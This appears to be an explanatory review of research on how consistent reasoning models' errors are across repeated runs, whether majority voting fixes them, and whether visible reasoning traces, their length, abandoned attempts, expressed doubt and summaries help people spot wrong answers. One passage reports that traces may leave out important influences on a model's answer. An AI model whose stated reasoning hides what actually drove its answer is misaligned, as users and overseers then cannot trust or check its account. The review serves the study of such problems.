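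Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all with reasoning. The tasks were graduate science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. The example questions in the prompt also changed between runs on GPQA and MMLU, so some of the variation on those two tests comes from the changing examples.

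### Longer reasoning and larger models

The researchers grouped the questions by the average length of a model's traces. Incoherence rose with trace length for every model and kind of task. But the models were also less accurate on questions with longer traces, so the difficulty of the questions could explain the pattern.

For each question, Hägele and colleagues split the runs at the median length. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer runs were clearly more incoherent. On SWE-bench, the same was true of runs in which the model took more actions.

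Setting a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. A higher effort setting is therefore not a sign of unstable errors, unlike a run that is unusually long for its question.

Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy MMLU questions. They were somewhat more incoherent on the hardest questions, though this trend was noisy. Larger Gemma 3 models also tended to be more incoherent on the hardest questions, but larger Llama 3 models did not.

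Here, "easy" and "hard" refer to how long a model reasons, not to how difficult people find a question. GPQA comes with human difficulty labels, and reasoning traces were, on average, about equally long in its three hardest categories. The study therefore doesn't show that errors vary more on questions that people find harder.

### Objections to the measure

In February 2026, a writer using the name RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the paper's technical definition of incoherence has little to do with what people normally mean by the word. Under that definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also considered the results on model size "mixed at best" and thought they provided no evidence about superintelligent AI.

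One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The paper now uses "error-incoherence". Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, another of the researchers, apologised for a hastily written blog post about the study but defended the paper. He accepted the point about the broken model. He said the effect of model size was complex, but the link between task length and incoherence was "extremely robust".

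Graham and colleagues make the more technical criticism that the incoherence score can rise as a model improves, even if its answers become more stable. When a model's most common answer is correct, all its errors count as variance, however rare they are. A model that is right eight times out of nine therefore gets the highest possible score, 1.000, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right answer once gets 0.125.

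The programming measure has the same property. For a single automatic test, the incoherence equals the share of runs that pass, so the example above gave 0.3 when 3 in 10 runs passed.

Graham and colleagues re-analysed the data on model size with four other measures, including how often two runs disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, so larger models gave more consistent answers overall. Their incoherence rose in some cases because consistent mistakes declined faster than variable ones.

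This objection is strong against the finding on model size but weaker against the finding on reasoning length. Accuracy was lower on questions with longer traces, which should have lowered the score, but the score rose. Accuracy hardly differed in the comparison within questions. Graham and colleagues did not repeat either of these tests with their own measures.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that longer runs produce more varied answers because a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the answer options than a short one. The pattern would then be a property of the questions and would reveal little about the models. This alternative explanation is reasonable, but it still assumes that the pattern is real.

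### The same model with reasoning on and off

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, studied the effect of switching on a model's reasoning. The study used the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, which can run with or without reasoning on the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Any difference between the two modes must therefore come from the reasoning, not from training or size. Althoubi also tested four other models. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times, which gave 74,944 answers in total, half of them from Qwen3.

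Althoubi's main measure, the collision index, is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, are identical. If a model gives n wrong answers to a problem, and nₐ of them are the particular answer a, then

collision index = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

If the correct answer is 8 and the wrong answers are 7, 7, 7 and 9, the three 7s contribute 3 × 2 = 6 and the 9 contributes 0, so the index is 6 / (4 × 3) = 0.5. Four different wrong answers would give an index of 0. The index is calculated only from wrong answers and requires at least two.

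It also captures differences between mistakes, which a record of successes and failures does not. METR's repeated runs usually all succeeded or all failed, but runs that all fail may still contain different mistakes.

The table shows the results for the smaller Qwen3 model. A problem counts as mostly wrong if at most three of the eight answers were correct.

| Benchmark | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on | Mostly wrong, reasoning off | Mostly wrong, reasoning on |
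|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (4 options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (10 options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 21.4% | 15.0% |

The larger model changed in the same direction on every benchmark, so wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. On multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. But the options are the same with reasoning on and off, so they can't explain the increase.

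Reasoning also lowered the share of problems that the model mostly got wrong, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6% across the ten comparisons. The remaining errors come from a smaller and harder set of problems, which complicates the comparison of wrong answers. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. One of the ten comparisons then had too few problems, and the index was higher with reasoning in the other nine.

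The size of the effect is uncertain. In four of the ten original comparisons, the 95% confidence interval included zero, and the ten are not independent because they involve only two models from one family. The main evidence is the consistent direction of the effect. Althoubi also points out that reasoning reduced the number of distinct answers to MATH-500 from 522 to 339 in the smaller model. This is weaker evidence of error concentration, because a model that makes fewer errors will usually produce fewer distinct answers anyway.

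### Why the two results are compatible

All the language models that Hägele and colleagues tested had reasoning switched on, and they compared longer runs with shorter ones, whereas Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning. Switching reasoning on could make a model's wrong answers more alike even if, among runs with reasoning, answers from the unusually long ones vary more.

Another difference is that incoherence depends on all the answers and the collision index only on the wrong ones, so both can rise at once. In this invented example, a model answers a four-option question eight times in each mode.

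| | Correct | Wrong option 1 | Wrong option 2 | Wrong option 3 | Incoherence | Collision index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| Reasoning on | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With reasoning, the model's most common answer is correct, so its two errors count entirely as variance. But the two errors are identical, so the collision index is at its maximum.

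The choice of measure can't explain everything, though. If accuracy stays the same on a question that a model mostly gets wrong, higher incoherence generally means that the wrong answers are more spread out. The longer runs in the study by Hägele and colleagues were about as accurate as the shorter ones but more incoherent, so their wrong answers probably matched less often. Reconciling the studies therefore also requires considering how the two comparisons differ.

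Two other results support this reading. Larger reasoning budgets slightly lowered incoherence in most models, which fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes errors more consistent. Althoubi also cites an experiment by Ghosal and colleagues in which forcing a model to continue past its natural stopping point made its answers more varied and less accurate.

Nobody has yet applied both measures to the same runs. Althoubi's published records include every answer and response length, so it would be fairly easy to check whether the collision index falls in longer runs.

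### What a majority vote can correct

Majority voting, or self-consistency, takes the most common answer from several runs. It works when the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging o4-mini's answers over several runs reduced variance in proportion to the number of runs but left the bias unchanged.

On MATH-500, voting over eight runs raised the smaller Qwen3 model's accuracy from 94.8% to 96.4% with reasoning and from 84.4% to 89.4% without it. The gain was larger without reasoning, where there were more errors to remove. Across all eight models, voting removed about a quarter of the errors on this benchmark, whether or not the models reasoned.

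Voting is unlikely to fix many of the remaining errors. By a rough calculation from Althoubi's figures, the smaller Qwen3 model with reasoning made between half and four-fifths of its errors on the 3.4% of MATH-500 problems that it got wrong in most runs. The correct answer can still win a vote on these problems if the wrong answers are split, but error concentration makes that less likely.

For this model, switching reasoning on also gave higher accuracy than voting, with fewer tokens. A single run with reasoning took about 5,300 tokens per problem and was 94.8% accurate. Eight runs without reasoning took about 9,600 tokens in total, and their majority answer was 89.4% accurate.

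Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to answers in which the model seems more confident, using eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote, and the weighted and plain votes nearly always chose the same answer.

### Asking twice

Two runs that agree may have made the same error. Althoubi's figures allow a rough estimate of how often this happens.

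Suppose a user asks the smaller Qwen3 model 100 GPQA questions twice each. For simplicity, assume that the model answers wrong both times on the questions it usually gets wrong, and right both times on the rest.

| | Both runs wrong | Different wrong answers | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 47 | 16 | 31 |
| Reasoning on | 34 | 8 | 26 |

Reasoning gives the user fewer wrong answers. It halves the errors that a second run would expose, but the errors that a second run would seem to confirm fall only from 31 to 26. When both runs are wrong, the user would notice the error about a third of the time without reasoning and less than a quarter of the time with it.

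Agreement between runs is still useful for ranking answers. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, a randomly chosen correct answer from this model had higher agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one about 80% of the time with reasoning and 87% without.

Agreement between runs is also weaker evidence that an answer is correct when fewer answers are possible. Suppose a model is right half the time on a question, so that two runs are both right 25% of the time and both wrong 25% of the time. If the answer is a number and wrong answers match only one time in five, 83% of agreements are correct. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so only half of agreements are correct. Wrong answers also always matched in the car wash test, which had two options.

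Repeated runs can agree on a multiple-choice answer partly because of its position in the list. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Kaihua Ding in which GPT-4.1, a model without extended reasoning, was wrong 48% of the time on GPQA Diamond even when more than 80% of its runs agreed. The 48% figure is approximate because it comes from separate test runs by students, who did not record the exact model version. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, so the runs had partly been agreeing on a position. Changing the order of the options when repeating a question removes this source of false agreement, but it does not remove a mistake that the model makes in any order.

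## What visible reasoning tells users about likely errors

Asking a question twice takes extra time and misses errors that recur. A user who can see the reasoning trace can look for warning signs in a single run, such as an unusually long trace, abandoned attempts or expressions of doubt. These signs would be most valuable on questions that seem easy, because the question itself gives the user no reason to check the answer. But they help only if they accompany errors and users notice them.

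### Trace length

On the ARC grid puzzles, models that failed tended to write more than models that solved the same grid. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared trace lengths across a whole set of problems. They ran four models three times on each of 150 problems from MATH-500, then sorted each model's 450 traces by length into ten equal groups. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, shows the share of a model's errors that a user would find by checking only the longest fifth of its traces. Checking a random fifth would find 20%.

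| Model | Accuracy, shortest tenth | Accuracy, best tenth | Accuracy, longest tenth | Errors in the longest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% | 93.3% | 44.4% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 84.4% | 91.1% | 24.4% | 43% |
| QwQ-32B | 84.4% | 93.3% | 73.3% | 27% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93.3% | 100.0% | 84.4% | 25% |

A very long trace is a useful warning of error with the two DeepSeek models, but much less so with QwQ and Qwen3. With Qwen3, a short trace is more informative, since 87 of its 90 shortest traces led to correct answers. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek models write at length when a problem is hard for them, while QwQ and Qwen3 do so regardless of difficulty. If so, users need to know how long a model's traces usually are before they can interpret an unusually long or short one.

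The token limit may also explain part of the difference. The reported cap was 8,192 tokens per trace, but the longest tenth of Qwen3's traces averaged 8,898 words, which would normally take more tokens than the cap allows. The cap therefore can't have worked the same way for every model. If it cut off some of R1's longest traces before the answer, the answers in those failures would be missing, which a user would notice anyway.

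The trace-length groups also mix easy and hard problems, so a long trace may only indicate that the problem was hard for the model. This is new information if the problem looked easy to the user, but adds little if the user could already see that it was difficult. Accuracy by trace length alone does not show which case applies.

### Abandoned attempts

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) controlled for difficulty by comparing traces for the same question. Ten reasoning models each answered 300 competition mathematics questions and 198 graduate science questions, 16 times per question. For most models, the longer traces on a question were less likely to end in the right answer.

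Another measure, the failed-step fraction, predicted errors more consistently. It is the number of steps in approaches the model abandoned, divided by the total number of steps in the trace. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking switched off, turn each trace into a diagram and mark the abandoned steps. A higher fraction was associated with lower accuracy for all ten models in both mathematics and science.

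The researchers also used the failed-step fraction to choose between answers, generating 64 attempts at each 2025 AIME problem and picking the one with the lowest fraction. This was roughly 5 to 13 percentage points more accurate than picking at random. Claude marked the steps without having the correct answers, so a product could calculate the fraction for any question. A person reading thousands of words probably wouldn't count steps, but might notice that the model keeps starting over.

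Abandoned steps in a trace can warn users of an error only if the model detects that something has gone wrong. Feng and colleagues point out that a trace can lead to a wrong answer even though every step in it counts as successful. For example, a model that immediately gives the wrong advice to walk to the car wash has no abandoned steps in its trace.

These signs were also most clearly linked to accuracy on the harder mathematics questions. On easier ones the results were mixed, and a few DeepSeek models were sometimes more accurate when they wrote more. The signs are least dependable on easy questions, where a user would most like a warning.

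Abandoned attempts may also affect the model's final answer. Feng and colleagues took 80 traces in which DeepSeek-R1 had ended with a wrong answer, cut each one off after the last abandoned attempt and had the model continue it eight times. The model reached the right answer in 9.7% of continuations, and in 23.8% when they deleted that attempt first.

Someone reading "this approach is a dead end" would assume that the approach no longer matters, but the experiment suggests that it still does. Some of the gain may come from how the traces were chosen. All of them had failed, so deleting almost any late part might have removed whatever caused the failure.

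### Expressions of doubt

In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reasoning model's expressions of doubt are a reliable warning of error. They used 15,282 traces from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. About half the models handled only text, and the rest also handled images. GPT-4o labelled each trace for behaviours such as expressing doubt or correcting an earlier step. Depending on the benchmark, reasoning models expressed doubt in 25% to 85% of their responses, compared with 4% to 28% for ordinary models.

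Across all the questions, text traces that expressed doubt led to correct answers 14 percentage points less often than those that didn't, and the gap for image traces was 16 points. In a follow-up test, the small model Qwen3-4B answered 250 MATH-500 problems eight times each, so that traces for the same problem could be compared. In those comparisons, accuracy was practically the same whether or not the trace expressed doubt when thinking was on, but 9 points lower for traces that expressed doubt when thinking was off.

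Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that doubt in a model's reasoning often fails to predict errors. Whether that holds for a user depends on what the user is comparing. Someone choosing between two attempts at the same problem would learn nothing from this model's doubt. But most people have one answer to each of many questions and want to know which answers to check. Doubt is useful to them because it marks the questions that the model finds hard.

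Even when a model's expressed doubt predicts its errors, it helps users find them only modestly. Suppose a model expresses doubt in 50 of 100 answers and is right on 56% of those and 70% of the rest. Checking the 50 doubtful answers would find 22 of the 37 errors, or 59%, while checking 50 answers at random would find about half.

Another label, which records whether a text model's expressed certainty matched the strength of its reasoning, is less useful to users than its results suggest. The model's answers were right 99.6% of the time when the two matched and 20.0% of the time when they did not. GPT-4o, unlike a user, could see the correct answer when it assigned the labels, and a judge who knows that an answer is wrong will easily find the model's confidence misplaced.

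The same caution applies to self-correction, which was associated with a 27-point gain in accuracy when Qwen3-4B reasoned about the same problem. This is compatible with the finding that abandoned attempts are a bad sign if self-correction usually means that the model repaired a mistake, while many abandoned approaches mean that it kept searching for one that worked. A reader who sees a model revise its reasoning has to judge whether the revision was an improvement, which can take nearly as much work as checking the answer.

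### Mistakes in the trace itself

A more careful user might read the trace as a worked solution and reject the answer if a step is wrong. This assumes that right answers come with sound steps. That is hard to check in ordinary text, so Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used artificial school mathematics problems for which a program can determine exactly which quantities each step should use. They trained very small language models (124 million parameters) only on correct traces for problems of up to 15 operations, then tested the models on longer problems.

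| Operations needed | Accuracy | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

On the longest problems, nearly a third of the correct answers came from traces that failed the check. Just over half of those traces had no faulty arithmetic or undefined names, but nearly all of that half used the wrong quantity in some step. A reader could find this error only by going back to the problem.

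The check is strict, though. If two quantities both happen to equal 21, a step that uses the wrong one fails even though the result is the same.

The counts allow a rough estimate of how many correct answers a user would reject by discarding every answer with a flawed trace. At 23 operations, the model got 2,376 of 4,096 problems right and 1,720 wrong. Of the correct answers, 750 had invalid traces. If all the wrong answers did too, about 30% of the rejected answers would have been correct. A mistake in the trace would then be good but far from conclusive evidence that the answer is wrong.

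The researchers also trained a model on traces in which the first tenth of the sentences was scrambled into nonsense. It was as accurate as the normal model, scoring 83.9% at 20 operations, although none of its traces passed the check. A trace can therefore help a model reach an answer even if a reader can't make sense of it.

These models are thousands of times smaller than commercial ones and learned a single kind of problem by imitation, so the percentages are not evidence about current products, as Puduppully and colleagues acknowledge. But traces became less trustworthy as the problems differed more from the training data, and that trend may carry over.

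A trace can also be sound and still leave out what led the model to its answer. Puduppully and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) for the finding that traces may omit important influences on an answer. Users cannot find these omitted influences by reading the trace more carefully.

### Which formats help people find errors

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (September 2026), Lim, Shin and Hong compared six formats for presenting a model's reasoning. GPT-5 solved each problem in all six formats, and the researchers planted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the traces. Fifty people recruited through class announcements looked for the errors and later named their favourite format.

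| Format | Votes as favourite | False alarms on correct traces | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan, then its execution | 13 | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 11 | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Smaller problems solved in order | 11 | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 7 | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| A direct answer | 3 | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| One of several chains, chosen by majority | 0 | 12.5% | 73.2% |

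Lim and colleagues emphasise that the format people preferred was among the worst for locating errors, while plain reasoning was the best. But this mismatch comes mostly from one format. The favourite led by only two votes, and the two formats tied for second were the two best for locating errors.

The difference in false-alarm rates also comes from only a few people. About half of the 50 participants saw a correct trace in any given format, so 7.7% is about two people and 20.8% about five. The gap in locating errors between plain reasoning and the plan format is much larger and less likely to be due to chance. Some comparisons are uneven because the researchers planted errors in only two of the formats on one of the three problem sets.

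### Missing steps and confident wording

People overlook some kinds of error much more often than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one explanation each for a model's verdict on whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The researchers left some explanations intact and edited the others to skip an important step, contradict themselves or include an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

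| Explanation | People who reported an error | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Step missing | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

The share of people who reported an error was only 24 percentage points higher when a step was missing than when the explanation was intact. Some readers may reasonably have thought the missing step was too obvious to mention. To notice an omission, unlike a contradiction, readers have to think of something that isn't on the page. They face the same difficulty with the car wash question, where a wrong answer doesn't mention that the car has to be there too.

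People who missed the error in a flawed explanation gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12, almost as high as the rating from people who read an intact explanation. Those who noticed the error gave it 1.99. Trust also correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82). If the same holds for factual questions, showing the steps will do little to help readers who have made the same mistake as the model.

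Park and colleagues also varied the wording and found that 50.4% of participants reported an error when it included hedges such as "might" or "perhaps", compared with 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it included phrases such as "without doubt". Average trust hardly changed. The researchers conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny.

However, these percentages appear to include the intact explanations, where any reported error is a false alarm. Confident wording may therefore have prevented some false alarms as well as some correct detections. The effect was strongest when a step was missing, so at least part of it was a drop in correct detections.

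Readers thus seem to respond to hedging. In the traces that Nyandwi and colleagues studied, hedging helped a little in deciding which questions to check, but not in choosing between a reasoning model's answers to the same question. The moral study used edited explanations rather than reasoning models' traces, so the two studies are only loosely comparable.

### Full traces in front of readers

*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents software that groups the steps of complete DeepSeek-R1 traces into phases, such as a first solution and later checks, and displays them as one of two interactive diagrams. Eighteen people compared the diagrams with the raw text. They gave the diagrams a median usefulness rating of 8 out of 10 and the raw text 4, and one participant said of the raw trace, "I just give up on reading it".

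The diagrams did not help people judge whether the answer was right. Seventeen of the 18 participants judged correctly with the raw text, 17 with one diagram and 16 with the other. But there was almost no room for improvement, because the three questions were easy to check without any trace. One asked how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. People found the diagrams easier to use and were better at describing what the model had done, but the study does not show whether the diagrams would help them catch more wrong answers.

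R1's traces also show why repeated checking is an ambiguous sign. On the question about the clips, 65% of R1's steps went back over earlier work, and on a reading question 88% did. Some participants became more doubtful on seeing so much checking and hesitation. On questions this simple, the checking was mostly routine, so a user who took it as a sign of trouble would have worried unnecessarily.

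Other recent work also distinguishes liking an explanation from judging it well. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) summarises several such studies. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes et al., 2026) found that people's subjective ratings rose but their performance did not improve. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun et al., 2026) found that when people verified facts, the certainty expressed in the reasoning changed how much they relied on it. A third study found that highlighting the supporting facts in an explanation helped people recognise correct answers but could also make incorrect ones more persuasive.

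Most of the evidence on finding errors comes from short or edited texts. The traces in the six-format comparison averaged about four steps, while the longest tenth of R1's traces on MATH-500 averaged more than 4,500 words. An error is easier to find in four steps than in a long trace, which may contain dozens of mistakes that the model later corrected, so that a reader has to work out which of them still matter.

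The best format may therefore depend on the length of the trace. Plain text did best at four steps, but structure that made little difference or even hindered readers in a short trace might help someone reading thousands of words.

### What products show, and what a summary removes

Many users never see the reasoning trace. According to Conklin and North, who checked the companies' documentation in September 2026, OpenAI's developer API provides summaries but hides the reasoning text, while the APIs for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 return it. Chat apps built on the same models may show users more or less than the APIs provide.

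At low effort settings, some models skip the extra reasoning on simple questions, so a user who gets a wrong answer to a question that looked trivial may have no visible reasoning to check.

People find summaries of reasoning traces much easier to follow than the raw traces. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance? (2025)*, separate groups of participants read different versions of the reasoning behind five answers and rated how understandable they found it. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave raw DeepSeek-R1 traces 3.46 and summaries of those traces 4.55.

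Summarising a reasoning trace removes most of the possible warning signs of an error. A short summary doesn't show how long the trace was, and it may leave out abandoned approaches and hedging. Felder and colleagues add that summarising breaks the link between a statement and the steps it came from, so readers can no longer inspect those steps.

A summary can also hide a contradiction. If a model reaches a conclusion and later assumes the opposite, a fluent summary may keep only the second claim. The reader would then have to notice a missing step, and people in the moral study caught missing steps far less often than contradictions.

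Users could still get some of this information in another form. If an app displays how long the model worked, a user can spot an unusually long run, although the time also depends on the hardware. A summary could state how many approaches the model tried and abandoned, since software can extract abandoned steps without access to the right answer. This count would not reveal errors that the model never detected, and developers would need to test whether people act on it.
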